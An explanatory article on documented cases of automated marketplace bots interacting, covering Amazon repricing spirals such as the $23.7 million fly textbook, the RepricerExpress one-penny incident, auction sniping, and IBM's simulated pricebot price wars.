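# Automated bots interacting in online marketplaces: documented cases and how they fail

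## What marketplace bots are and how they come to react to one another

A marketplace bot is a program that observes an online platform and acts on it without a person approving each action. Shops use bots to change prices, collectors to bid in auctions, advertisers to buy space on web pages, and traders to place orders for shares and cryptocurrencies. The person or firm a bot acts for is its principal. Older literature uses the term "software agents". *Agent-mediated electronic commerce* (Guttman, Moukas and Maes, 1998) describes these as programs that people can delegate a task to and that run continuously and partly on their own.

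People and businesses use bots for routine work, such as keeping a shop's thousands of prices current day and night. On a busy platform, many of the prices and bids that a bot observes come from other bots, so the outcome depends on how their rules interact. Often nothing unusual happens, but in 2011 such an interaction drove the price of a textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million.

### The four parts of a bot

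To predict what a bot will do, one needs to know what it observes, the rule it applies, the action it takes and how often it acts. A repricer, for example, is software that automatically changes a seller's prices in response to rivals' prices. It might observe the cheapest rival offer, apply the rule "one cent less, but never below $8", post the new price, and repeat this every twenty minutes. Such a repricer has no information about whether anyone is buying or whether a person or a program set the rival's price. In a language-model agent, a large language model's interpretation of loosely worded goals takes the place of an arithmetic rule, and *Agentic markets* treats this as the break with earlier rule-based systems.

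Suppose a second seller lists the same product with a repricer that matches the cheapest rival down to a floor of $9. Both sellers start at $12.00. The first repricer drops to $11.99, the second matches it, and they continue down by a cent a round. After 300 rounds the second repricer reaches its floor of $9.00, and the first settles at $8.99. Neither seller chose $8.99, and neither program contains an instruction to cut the price by a quarter. The price falls through a feedback loop in which each bot's output becomes the other's input. This can happen even if the two programmers have never heard of each other, as long as each program responds to something the other changes.

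The more often bots make changes, the less time people have to notice. If each seller makes one change every twenty minutes, the 300 rounds take 100 hours, or just over four days, but at one change per second they take five minutes.

*Enhancing E-Health Information Systems with Agent Technology* reproduces a definition of an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, partly to influence what it will sense later. A simple repricing bot only partly fits this definition, because its actions change what it will observe next but nobody wrote its rule with that effect in mind. Much of the trouble in online marketplaces starts with this unplanned feedback.

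### Early bots: shopping, haggling and sniping

The first commercial bots each lacked some part of what a price loop needs. BargainFinder, which Andersen Consulting built in the 1990s, could only collect prices. When a shopper named a particular product, such as a music CD, it looked up the price on nine merchants' websites and displayed the results. According to Guttman and colleagues, a third of the CD merchants blocked its requests because they did not want to compete on price alone, while about as many little-known merchants asked to join. A later program, Jango, got around the blocking by sending each request from the shopper's own browser, so merchants could not distinguish its requests from a customer's. Neither program set prices, but they made it easier to collect rivals' prices by machine, and researchers at IBM later simulated what would happen once sellers used programs of their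 own to set prices in response.

Kasbah, a marketplace that the MIT Media Lab built in 1996, had bots for both buyers and sellers. A seller gave an agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price, a deadline and one of three curves for lowering the price over time. Buying agents worked the same way in reverse. The paper *Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes, describes an agent selling the ace of spades, with an asking price that fell in a straight line from 100 to 50 over 226 seconds. One buying agent raised its offer from 50 to 85 over the same period, and another went from 70 to 110 over 286 seconds. At those rates, the seller's price and the second buyer's offer meet after about 83 seconds, near 82.

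A Kasbah agent's asking price therefore depended on how much time had passed. Other agents' prices affected which agents it approached and which deal it made, but they did not change its price curve, so two sellers' agents could not drive each other's asking prices down.

The reactions came from the bots' owners instead. On 30 October 1996 the Media Lab gave each of 171 symposium guests three objects and 50 units of play money, and let their agents trade for six hours. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, reports that 510 of the 625 agents made a deal. Users changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average. When a guest spread a rumour that everybody would get a free watch, owners hurried to alter their watch-buying agents and the price of watches plummeted. It picked up again once people learned that the rumour was false.

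The agents' design did partly cause another failure in the trial, in which some guests bought more than they could pay for. Each buying agent had a maximum offer but no information about its owner's total funds, so a guest with 50 units and three agents authorised to spend 40 each could end up owing 120. Misunderstandings, slow sales and a relaxed attitude to play money also contributed. Chavez and colleagues suggested a cap on the combined spending of each owner's agents. They had already made the agents simpler than planned, because early tests suggested that people were uneasy about delegating to a program they could not predict. Smith (1998) described the follow-up system in *Kasbah@MIT*.

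On eBay, bots bid against one another for real money. eBay's own software bids by proxy. A bidder enters a maximum, and the software raises the bid by the smallest permitted step whenever somebody else bids, until it reaches that maximum. eSnipe, a service that by its own account dates to 1999, waits until the last seconds to submit its user's bid. Many people don't enter their true maximum at the start, and Roth and Ockenfels explained in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* why bidding late helps against them. Suppose a rival would go up to $100 but has so far entered only $40, planning to raise it if necessary. An early bid of $90 prompts the rival to go higher and loses, but the same bid seconds before the close wins at a little over $40.

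Amazon also ran auctions at the time, but unlike on eBay, any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction by another ten. In 480 auctions from late 1999 and early 2000, Roth and Ockenfels found a much larger share of bids in the closing seconds on eBay than on Amazon. Experienced bidders also bid later on eBay but earlier on Amazon, which procrastination alone would not easily explain. The two sites differed in size and clientele, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but it is good evidence that a platform's rules affect which bots are worth using.

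Sniping also had drawbacks. In 2000, eSnipe placed more than 4,200 bids a day, and that September 4.5 percent of its bids failed to get through. According to Backus, new eBay buyers who lost to a snipe were between 4 and 18 percent less likely to return. When eSnipe was auctioned on eBay in December 2000, the winning bid of $35,877.77 arrived fourteen seconds before the close.

### Amazon Marketplace

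Amazon Marketplace made all the parts of a loop available to ordinary sellers, and it is the main setting for the retail cases. Many sellers offer the same product on a single page. Most purchases go through the Buy Box (now called the Featured Offer), the panel that sends the customer to one chosen seller. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) cites an estimate that 82 percent of sales go through it. The other sellers are listed on a separate page that few shoppers open.

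Amazon does not publish the formula behind the choice, so the three researchers trained a statistical model to predict the winner from what they could see. The model was right 75 to 85 percent of the time on products with many sellers, compared with 50 to 60 percent for always picking the cheapest seller. The two measures of how far a seller's price was above the lowest made up 69 percent of the model's weight, and customer feedback made up most of the rest. A seller therefore has a strong reason to stay close to the lowest price but less reason to be the lowest. The selection program is also part of the interaction, because it reacts to the sellers' prices and they react to its choices.

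Amazon also let sellers subscribe to near-real-time notices of the twenty lowest prices on a product. Sellers could change their own prices by program, though no more than once every twenty minutes, according to the documentation at the time. Companies such as Sellery, Feedvisor and RepricerExpress used these features to offer repricers by monthly subscription, so a shop without a programmer could have one.

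### How many sellers use bots

Chen and colleagues made the best-known attempt to count them. They followed 1,641 best-selling products in two crawls, from September to December 2014 and from August to September 2015, and recorded sellers and prices every 25 minutes. (A trial at one-minute intervals had mostly added noise, because Amazon's servers briefly show old prices after a change.)

Nobody outside Amazon could see which sellers used software, so the researchers looked for prices that moved as if software were setting them. For each product, they compared each seller's prices over time with three targets: the lowest price among the other sellers, the second lowest, and Amazon's own price. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two series always rise and fall together and −1 when they always move in opposite directions. They classed a seller as probably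 algorithmic if the correlation with any target was at least 0.7, statistically significant, and based on at least twenty price changes.

This produced 543 sellers. They were only 2.4 percent of all sellers in the data, but 38 percent of those who had changed any price twenty times or more, and they were active on 513 of the products. That is 31 percent of the products. (A later summary, Chen and Wilson, in *Observing Algorithmic Marketplaces In-the-Wild*, gives 51 percent, apparently by dividing by the thousand products of the second crawl alone.)

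The number could be too low or too high. It rises to 918 sellers if the threshold is ten price changes instead of twenty. The method misses bots that respond to stock or sales instead of rivals' prices. It can also misclassify people as bots. If someone changes a price by hand twenty times and a rival's bot follows each time, the two price series correlate, and the test doesn't distinguish the leader from the follower. The share would probably be lower across Amazon as a whole, because best-sellers attract more sellers than ordinary products do.

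In one price history, a seller matched the lowest price among four rivals shortly after every change. On another product, Amazon itself appeared to match the lowest price when that price was above about $9 and to charge slightly more when it was below. Prices also changed more often on products with algorithmic sellers. The Buy Box price never changed for 2 percent of these products, compared with 20 percent of the others, though part of that gap arises because the researchers identified algorithmic sellers by their frequent price changes. They saw no runaway price in four months of data.

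A current figure for the share of sellers using bots is harder to find. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) still relies on a European Commission figure from 2017, when a majority of online firms tracked competitors' prices and two-thirds of those used software to do it, so at least a third of online firms had some automation then. The paper also cites 2023 research which found rule-based tools far more common in e-commerce than pricing systems that learn. Selling repricing software has become an industry. Amazon, BQool, Aura, Seller Snap and others offer repricers to sellers, and the Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025) counted over 60 companies selling price-optimisation services in Canada alone.

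### What counts as a case, and how far to trust it

Widespread automation alone does not show that bots have affected one another. An incident counts as a case of interacting bots only if at least two automated parties took part and a traceable record exists. A single program that misprices a shop's stock because its owner typed a wrong number does not count, however large the loss.

Official investigations provide the strongest evidence, because investigators can compel firms to hand over code, logs and messages, and so can establish both what the bots did and why. Transaction data come next, since they show the full sequence of events but usually not the rules that produced it. The Amazon crawls are slightly weaker than transaction data because they contain posted prices but no sales. However, anyone can check them, because Chen and colleagues put the prices, the code and the list of detected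 sellers online.

A single outside observer who records prices as they change can sometimes work out both bots' rules. The inference may be very convincing, but it rests on one person's notes and on guesses about motive. Laboratory simulations rank lower because their results did not happen in a market, although the researcher wrote every rule and so knows exactly what caused them. Press anecdotes rank last because they often consist of a trader's own account of a loss, with no log of the prices that led to it.

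This order applies to claims about what happened in a real market. A simulation is enough to show whether two given rules will drive a price up or down, and so is a hand calculation if the rules are as simple as those of the two repricers above.

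## Price spirals between repricing programs

The $23.7 million textbook was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a classic of developmental biology that was published in 1992 and later went out of print. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley looked for an extra copy on Amazon. The site listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen described what happened next in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

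He first suspected a joke by a graduate student with too much free time, but two sellers, "profnath" and "bordeebook", were each asking more than $1 million. Both looked like real businesses, with over 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings respectively in the previous year. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were within $5,000 of each other. By the end of that day, bordeebook's copy cost $3,536,675.57.

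Eisen watched for another week and worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. On 18 April bordeebook's copy reached $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's.

### The growth factor

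One full round consists of one change by each seller, so it multiplies bordeebook's price by both numbers:

new price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × old price ≈ 1.2684 × old price

The price therefore rose by almost 27 percent a round and doubled about every three days. Profnath's 0.17 percent discount offset almost none of bordeebook's markup.

Eisen's figures fit a price that rises by a factor of about 1.268429 each round. Eight rounds multiply a price by about 6.70. Starting from $3,536,675.57, they give roughly $23,698,700, which is within $50 of the peak he saw. The earlier prices also fit, since Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the more expensive copy's opening price as $2,198,177.95, and two rounds from there lead to $3,536,675, less than a dollar from the recorded figure.

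This record comes from a single outside observer and includes no code or statement from either seller. But the prices match the two rules to within a few parts per million over ten rounds, which is hard to explain without software.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long the loop had gone unnoticed. A price of $134.97 would take about 51 rounds to reach $23.7 million. If the two copies started near $134.97 and the rules never changed, they had already gone through about forty daily rounds when Eisen's colleague found them. Eisen had no earlier prices to check this estimate against.

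Any two sellers who price by percentages can be treated in the same way. Let one seller charge *a* times the other's price, and the other charge *b* times the first's. After *n* rounds, the starting price has been through *n* multiplications by *ab*:

price after *n* rounds = (*ab*)ⁿ × starting price

If *ab*, the product of the two sellers' multipliers, is greater than 1, the price rises without limit. If it is less than 1, the price falls towards zero, and if it is exactly 1, the price stays the same. If one seller undercuts by 10 percent and the other charges 5 percent more, the product is 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945, so their prices fall by 5.5 percent a round even though one of them always aims for the higher price. Profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21 percent to stop the fly book's price from rising. If three sellers each follow the next in a circle, the same rule applies to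 the product of all three multipliers. Eisen expected more sellers to produce stranger patterns that would be harder to work out from outside.

Prices rise much more slowly when the rules use fixed amounts instead of percentages. If one seller charges a cent less than the other, and the other charges $2 more than the first, the price rises by $1.99 a round. After 51 rounds it has risen by about $101, whereas under the percentage rules it went from $135 to $23.7 million in the same number of rounds.

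Dana Popescu's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce* describes a rule in which a seller with better ratings than its rival charges a minimum price plus a percentage of the rival's price. Suppose that seller charges $10 plus half of the rival's price, and the rival undercuts by 5 percent. The product of the two percentages is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Because this is below 1, the prices settle at about $19.05 and $18.10 from any starting point. Popescu compared such rules in a mathematical model and found that, with well-chosen numbers, they led the market to a stable price, and that their users did as well as sellers with more complex methods. Percentage pricing is therefore not dangerous in itself, but it causes trouble when two sellers choose their percentages separately and neither knows the product of the two.

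### Ceilings and sellers who ignore their rivals

As Popescu noted, neither of the programs pricing *The Making of a Fly* had a price limit. A limit in either program would have stopped the spiral. The table uses the sellers' actual multipliers and changes one condition at a time.

| Change | profnath settles at | bordeebook settles at |
|---|---|---|
| bordeebook has a ceiling of $200 | $199.66 | $200.00 |
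| profnath has a ceiling of $200 | $200.00 | $254.12 |
| bordeebook ignores profnath and stays at $134.97 | $134.74 | $134.97 |
| A third seller offers a new copy at a fixed $100, and profnath undercuts the cheapest new copy | $99.83 | $126.84 |

In the first two rows, one seller's ceiling limits both sellers' prices. The third row has no loop because only one seller is reacting. The outcome in the fourth row depends on which prices profnath's program compared, since a fixed-price seller can keep the others' prices down only if one of their rules takes that seller's price into account. Fifteen used copies were listed on the same page from $35.54, with no visible effect on either program.

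A price floor stops a downward spiral, unless one program raises its price again and starts a cycle. Without a floor, the price can fall to a penny, and sellers are sometimes content with that. In *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, the bookseller Dan Gregory (2011) explained that competing programs often drove used books down to one cent, while the sellers earned their money on the shipping charge. These sellers shipped hundreds or thousands of books a day at discounted postal rates.

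### Why nothing corrected the price

In most shops, when a price is far too high, the goods stop selling and the owner cuts the price. Here, neither program appears to have used sales as an input, so a lack of sales could not bring the prices down. Sellers also have little reason to worry about a single unsold copy of an out-of-print book, especially if they sell thousands of titles.

Neither program compared its result with anything outside the loop. Eisen wrote that the algorithms lacked a "sanity check", meaning a test such as whether the new price is more than ten times the old one, or more than any book of that kind has ever cost. Each new price was reasonable relative to the one before, and the rules dealt only with ratios, so nothing in them stopped the price from reaching an absurd level.

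The people involved seem not to have looked at the prices for weeks. Gregory, who priced his own firm's stock by hand, wrote that for many used books there was no one "steering the ship of market values", since the programmers knew nothing about books and the sellers did not check. The reason for the cut to $106.23 is unknown, though Eisen assumed that somebody finally noticed the price.

Infrequent repricing limited how high the price went. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* noted that the programs seemed to check prices only once a day. If both had repriced every twenty minutes, the limit in Amazon's documentation a few years later, the price would have climbed from $134.97 to $23.7 million in seventeen hours.

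Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price had risen again after the cut, to $237.19 on 23 April. Three days later, according to AskWoody, bordeebook had the only new copy on the site, at $976.98. Repeatedly applying the two multipliers to $106.23 produces neither price, so at least one seller had probably altered a rule or changed a price by hand. Later, Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly* reported eight new copies, the cheapest at $86.80 and one, from a different seller, at $7,000.

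### Why charge more than a rival?

Profnath's rule kept its copy slightly cheaper than bordeebook's. Bordeebook kept its price higher even though shoppers could see the cheaper copy, and Eisen's preferred explanation was that it did not have the book. It would have relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer, then bought profnath's copy to fill the order. Buying at $106.23 and selling at $134.97 would have left $28.74 before fees. This would also explain why bordeebook's price had to rise with profnath's, since bordeebook would lose money if profnath's copy cost more than its own customer had paid.

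Eisen presented this as a guess, but the practice exists, and sellers without stock can also take part in downward price spirals. *How Bots Seized Control of My Pricing Strategy*, written by Carlos Bueno in early 2012, describes what happened to his children's book, which was printed on demand and priced at $14.95. A marketplace seller offered it for $55.63, although only the printer could have had a new copy. Bueno concluded that the seller would buy one from Amazon if an order came. Two more such sellers joined in, and they undercut one another until the book cost less than its list price, trying to make up the difference on shipping. Amazon then cut its own price by 28 percent, to $10.76, and paid for the discount itself.

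A 2019 post on the blog Computational Complexity describes sellers who asked more than the normal price for a book and promised delivery dates well in the future. Its author guessed, as Eisen had, that these sellers would order the book only after selling it.

Gregory instead attributed high prices to some sellers who know little about books and price a copy at $55 when a rival charges $50, to suggest that their copy is in better condition or that they are a better class of bookseller. He added that a firm might underprice under one name and overprice under another. Eisen also considered reputation as a motive, but thought it was risky for a seller to rely on. All of these motives lead to a multiplier above 1, so the prices don't show which one a seller had.

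### Absurd prices with other causes

There is usually no evidence that an extreme price came from repricing programs reacting to each other, because a shopper sees one price at one moment. Newser's *Why a 2009 Romance Novel Costs $2,812.48 on Amazon* (2018) reported on a used paperback of *One Snowy Knight* listed at $2,630.52, when other copies on Amazon cost 99 cents plus shipping. The New York Times reporter who investigated such listings wrote to two of the sellers and got no reply, according to WRAL's *Amazon's Curious Case of the $2,630.52 Used Paperback*. Without a price history or an answer from the seller, a repricing loop, a typing error and a deliberate choice all remain possible causes.

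Guesses about a strange price can go badly wrong, as they did with the furniture retailer Wayfair in July 2020. Some of its storage cabinets cost as much as $14,500. An anonymous Reddit user claimed, without evidence, that they were a cover for child trafficking, partly because some shared names with missing children. Wayfair denied this and said the cabinets were industrial-grade and accurately priced. It said the supplier's photos and descriptions had not explained the cost, and that it had temporarily removed the listings to rename and improve them.

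Morris (2020), reporting on the affair in *What causes crazy-high prices on Wayfair and Amazon?*, gave several ordinary reasons for such prices. When small sellers on open marketplaces such as Amazon's run out of stock, they may use placeholder pricing, which means raising the price to something nobody would pay. This is quicker than removing the listing and restoring it later. Some larger brands also do this to hide an item while they fix a fault in its listing. Placeholder pricing does not explain the cabinet prices well, because Wayfair manages its own listings.

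A shop may also display a very expensive item to make another look cheap. Morris's example is a $429 Williams Sonoma bread machine that sold badly while sales of the $279 model beside it boomed. A program can also set an odd price because a supplier is low on stock, even with no rival involved.

A series of prices over time can distinguish a loop from a placeholder price or an expensive cabinet. A placeholder price jumps once and stays there, and the cabinet's price hardly changes. In a percentage loop, two prices change in turn and the ratios between them repeat, which is how Eisen recognised the loop on the second day.

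### RepricerExpress and the one-penny sale

Nobody is known to have paid a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*. A price that is far too high usually just loses the seller a sale, but one that is far too low is riskier because it attracts buyers within minutes.

On Friday 12 December 2014, between about 7 and 8 pm, products from many independent sellers appeared on Amazon's UK site for as little as 1p. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a repricing service from Derry in Northern Ireland. Word spread quickly on social media, and ChannelX (2014), a news site for online sellers, quoted a shopper who had bought an incense holder she did not need.

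RepricerExpress stopped sending wrong prices within about an hour, but restoring the old ones took several more hours. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported the company's emails to its customers. At 21:33 the company was still looking for the cause, at 23:08 it was restoring the prices sellers had originally loaded, and early on Saturday it called the work largely complete.

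Reports of the damage vary widely. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports that up to 75 million items and more than 2,000 sellers were affected, while The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* reports that hundreds of items were sold. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the first counts mispriced items and the second counts sales.

The best-documented loss is that of Go2Games, a video-game retailer, which told Channel 4 News that it had sent out goods worth £10,990.78 to customers who paid £146.59 in total. At 1p each, that sum would have bought 14,659 items worth an average of 75p, which is too low for video games. Either many items sold for more than 1p or the total includes delivery charges. A seller who commented on ChannelX's report said that only part of his stock had dropped to 1p, mostly on Amazon's German site.

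Judith Blackford of the baby-clothes shop Kiddymania told Sky News that she had lost about £20,000 overnight. Daniel Pizzey of Baby Best Buy put his loss at £25,000 to £30,000, according to Derry Daily's *Derry Company in More Trouble Over 1p Amazon Pricing Error* (2014). He said that 30 to 40 orders a minute had come in, some for 40 or 50 of the same item. MCV's *Amazon sellers hit by 1p sales glitch* mentions a seller who sold 59 mobile phones to one customer for a penny each. Richard Burri of the American shop Pens and Leather told City AM, in *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch*, that he might have lost stock worth around $80,000.

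These figures are all the sellers' own estimates, made within days and often before they knew which orders Amazon would cancel. Some sellers may have counted stock at its selling price instead of what they had paid for it. The largest claim in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* was £100,000 of stock within two hours. In an email to customers, which a reader posted on ChannelX, a seller also claimed £100,000 of stock and said that more than 10,000 units had sold for under £100 in total. At a penny each, 10,000 units come to £100, so that account is roughly consistent.

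### How automatic dispatch made it worse

A seller's losses depended largely on where the goods were stored. Sellers who packed their own parcels could see the orders and cancel them. The seller who commented on ChannelX noticed one strange order, set his stock quantities to zero and lost almost nothing.

Sellers who used Fulfilment by Amazon had no such chance, because Amazon stores their goods in its own warehouses and ships them without asking the seller to approve each parcel. Many probably did not know there was anything to approve. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* singled out businesses that left pricing to a repricer and everything else to Amazon, since they had nobody in a position to notice the problem. The article also reported, secondhand, that Amazon cancelled many orders but had already shipped those with priority or two-day delivery.

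Amazon said it had immediately cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders, but the rest were hard to stop. Blackford said her orders were still going out after she asked Amazon to cancel them. Craig Constantinides of Go2Games stopped the orders from his own warehouse, but about £11,000 of orders shipped from Amazon's warehouses. He estimated that £358,000 of his stock had been wrongly priced, so only about 3 percent of it by value was shipped. He told The Guardian that he could have lost more than £300,000 if Amazon's warehouses had held more of his stock.

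Cancelling orders also hurt sellers' ratings, because Amazon automatically scores sellers on cancelled orders and customer feedback. Stuart Cameron, who ran two cosmetics shops, told City AM that his account had gone from "100 per cent excellent" to poor within hours. Another seller told EcommerceBytes that some shops had already lost the Buy Box because of bad feedback. RepricerExpress passed on Amazon's assurance that it would not penalise the sellers, but the scoring programs could not detect exceptional cases, so people had to remove the penalties afterwards.

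Customers had no clear right to the goods. Richard Lloyd of the consumer organisation Which? told Channel 4 News that retailers do not usually have to honour an obvious pricing mistake, and that some shops' terms create no contract until the goods leave the warehouse or even arrive. Such terms protected sellers who had not yet shipped the goods. Several sellers who had already shipped could only write to their customers and ask for the goods back.

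Amazon wrote to Go2Games that it would not reimburse anyone for their losses, and referred Go2Games to the software company, RepricerExpress. RepricerExpress apologised but had offered no money by 17 December. A policy researcher argued in City AM's *As vendors count the cost of the Amazon 1p glitch* that the sellers had accepted terms of service that made them liable for such losses.

### Feedback loop or failed price floor?

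The two accounts of what went wrong are incompatible. Fortune wrote that the software "generated a self-reinforcing loop" in which it repriced goods down to a penny. Popescu similarly wrote that a rule set each seller's price slightly below the competitors', and that without constant supervision prices plunged. Practical Ecommerce instead described a failed safeguard, in which RepricerExpress was supposed never to go below the seller's minimum price but somehow did.

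To test the loop explanation, suppose two sellers start at £20 and take turns cutting their price to slightly below the other's. The table shows how many cuts it takes to reach 1p, counting both sellers' cuts, and how often a cut must happen to get there in one hour.

| Size of each cut | Cuts from £20 to 1p | Time between cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | 1,999 | 1.8 seconds |
| 1 percent | about 756 | 4.8 seconds |
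| 10 percent | about 72 | 50 seconds |
| 50 percent | about 11 | 5.5 minutes |

The figure for 1 percent comes from solving 20 × 0.99ⁿ = 0.01, which gives *n* = ln 2000 ÷ −ln 0.99 ≈ 756. Prices come in whole pennies, so the actual number of cuts depends on rounding. If the software always rounds down, every cut below £1 is a full penny, and the total drops to roughly 360 cuts.

Ordinary repricing was far slower than that. If two sellers each change their price every twenty minutes, they make six cuts in an hour, which at 1 percent each lower a £20 price to £18.83. One participant in an undated discussion on Amazon's seller forum, *Super fast repricing AND prices higher?*, says that most outside repricers update every two to five minutes and that a few are nearly instant. At two minutes, two sellers make sixty cuts in an hour, which lower the price to about £10.94. Reaching 756 cuts in an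 hour would take about 25 sellers on the same listing, each cutting in turn every two minutes.

The price also had to fall in less than an hour. One seller wrote on an Amazon message board that $15,000 worth of stock was gone within 40 minutes, so those goods must have been almost free early on.

A loop between undercutting programs should also have stopped once one of them reached a working price floor. For thousands of unrelated products to reach 1p in the same hour, the floors must have been missing or broken for one seller after another. A loop therefore explains the drop only if the floors also failed. Failed floors could explain it without a loop, though not where the figure of 1p came from.

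The arithmetic doesn't rule out a loop between rival sellers who subscribe to the same service, because the company's computers hold both sets of rules and don't have to wait for Amazon between steps. The seller who started the forum discussion had assumed that repricing worked this way, with the program going straight to the end result of both rules. If both rules undercut and neither has a floor, that result is zero, or 1p if the site allows nothing lower. No evidence has come out that RepricerExpress worked like this.

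The company's own statement suggests that the fault was on its side. Brendan Doherty, the chief executive, said that the problem "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon", which describes faulty output and does not mention competition between sellers. That weekend he was still promising to find the cause. The story of a price loop seems to have begun as an inference from the software's purpose. In thinkTRIBE's *What can be learnt from Amazon's website price glitch*, the writer admitted not knowing the root cause but could "imagine" two shops racing each other down to a penny.

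A better-explained incident at another repricer, Informed, shows that a program can drive a price down without any action by a rival. Pingoru's *Informed Repricer incident* (2018) reproduces the company's own analysis. In April 2018, Informed made a small change to speed up its database. The change accidentally left the seller's identity blank when the program looked up who held the Buy Box, so the program kept cutting the price to win the Buy Box even when its own customer already held it.

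Informed found the cause four days after the first complaint, by which time the fault had affected about 200 users. Two earlier repairs had failed because the engineers thought the program was ignoring a setting. But the minimum prices still worked and stopped further cuts, so sellers lost only part of their margin even though the fault lasted for days. By comparison, some sellers sold out of stock during a fault of about an hour at RepricerExpress.

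False information from the marketplace can have a similar effect. In *Possible Pricing Error*, a thread that Seller_12pMeBWoPHK1S started on the same Amazon forum, sellers complained that Amazon had begun to report delivery charges that did not exist. One seller's repricer subtracted the nonexistent charge from the price, and goods that normally cost £6 sold more than 300 times at 67p. The sellers blamed Amazon's data feed, which would mean that the repricer itself worked correctly, but the thread contains no reply from Amazon.

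RepricerExpress is therefore a weak example of repricing programs driving each other's prices down, although people often cite it as one. The best-supported explanation is a fault in one company's software. The interaction that witnesses described came afterwards, when Amazon's order and dispatch systems accepted the wrong prices and shipped the goods before anyone could intervene.

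## Price cycles: undercutting followed by resets

The two repricers that drove each other's prices down from $12.00 came to rest because the second, which matched its rival, stayed at its $9.00 floor. Suppose the second seller changes one setting, so that its program goes back up to $12.00 when it can no longer match. The first 300 rounds are the same as before, and then the following happens:

1. The first repricer cuts its price to $8.99.
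2. The second cannot match $8.99 without going below its floor, so it resets to $12.00.
3. The first, whose rule is to charge a cent less than the cheapest rival, moves up to $11.99.
4. The second matches $11.99, and the undercutting starts again.

If each seller makes one change every twenty minutes, prices fall for just over four days, rise by a third in less than an hour, and then fall again. They change direction because one rule has a threshold, whereas the price of *The Making of a Fly* kept rising because the product of the two multipliers never changed.

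Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* (Zhang and Feng, 2011) traces the idea to a 1925 work in which Edgeworth criticised the standard theory of price competition. That theory predicts that two sellers of the same product will cut prices until they only cover their costs, and then keep them there. Edgeworth argued that prices would keep moving. Economists later found such cycles in retail petrol prices, long before most online shops had repricers.

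### IBM's simulated price wars

In the late 1990s, a group at IBM tried to forecast what would happen once programs set most prices. In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart (1999) simulated a market with five sellers and 1,000 buyers. The product cost each seller 0.50 and was worth 1.00 to every buyer. Three-quarters of the buyers bought from the cheapest seller, as people with a price-comparison program would. The others picked a seller at random.

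In the best-known run, each seller's program chose the price that would earn the most given its rivals' current prices, without considering how they might respond. The researchers called this rule "myoptimal", short for "myopically optimal". In practice, such a program either undercuts the cheapest rival by the smallest permitted step, 0.002, or charges 1.00, which loses the bargain hunters and leaves only the buyers who choose at random.

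At 1.00, a seller gets a fifth of the random buyers, which is 5 percent of all buyers. The cheapest seller gets those 5 percent and the 75 percent who are bargain hunters. The profits, per unit sold in the whole market, are therefore:

profit at 1.00 = 0.05 × (1.00 − 0.50) = 0.025

profit as the cheapest seller at price *p* = 0.80 × (*p* − 0.50)

The two are equal when *p* is 0.53125. Above that price it pays to undercut, so the sellers cut in turn, about 230 times, until the lowest price is close to 0.53. Undercutting is then no longer worthwhile, so the next seller to act resets its price to 1.00. The others follow one by one, until only the cheapest seller still has a low price. That seller then raises its price to just below 1.00, where it can still keep all the bargain hunters. The next seller to act undercuts it.

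The programs had no preset minimum price. The mix of buyers determined the price at which undercutting gave way to a reset. If every buyer had been a bargain hunter, the price would have fallen to cost, and if every buyer had chosen at random, all five sellers would have charged 1.00. Greenwald and Kephart proved that with a mix of the two, at least one seller could always earn more by changing its price.

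The sellers still made a profit during the price wars, averaging 0.0515 each. That was about half of the 0.10 each would have made if all five had charged 1.00 throughout, but twice what they made when they drew their prices at random in the proportions derived from game theory for this market. They did fairly well because the price fell at a steady rate, so it spent as much time near the top of its range as near the bottom.

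The cycles appeared again with a different mix of buyers. In *Shopbot Economics*, a set of slides dated July 1999, Kephart and Greenwald let a quarter of the buyers look at one price, half at two and a quarter at all five. Prices still cycled, with an average profit of 0.0524. *Price dynamics and quality in information markets*, which builds on a 1998 paper from the IBM group, reports that prices settled down when buyers cared mainly about quality, but that most pricing rules led to large cyclical price wars when buyers cared mainly about price.

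Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, tested a different rule that ignored rivals and so might have avoided the price wars. A seller using it kept moving its price in the same direction until its profit fell, then reversed direction. In a market where a cartel would have earned 0.05 per seller, five sellers using this rule earned 0.0387 each, compared with 0.0337 for five myoptimal sellers. But when one of the five was myoptimal, it earned 0.0690 and the other four earned 0.0225 each. Every seller therefore had a reason to switch to the myoptimal rule, although all five would earn less if they all switched.

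In a market with two sellers, the researchers shortened the price war by replacing one myoptimal program with one that learned from experience how its prices would affect later profits. The learning program undercut as usual until the rival's price was about 0.196. It then cut its own price straight to 0.037, and the rival did best by going back up to 0.50. Skipping the least profitable part of the war raised the learning program's profit from 0.0892 to 0.1089, and its rival's to 0.1076.

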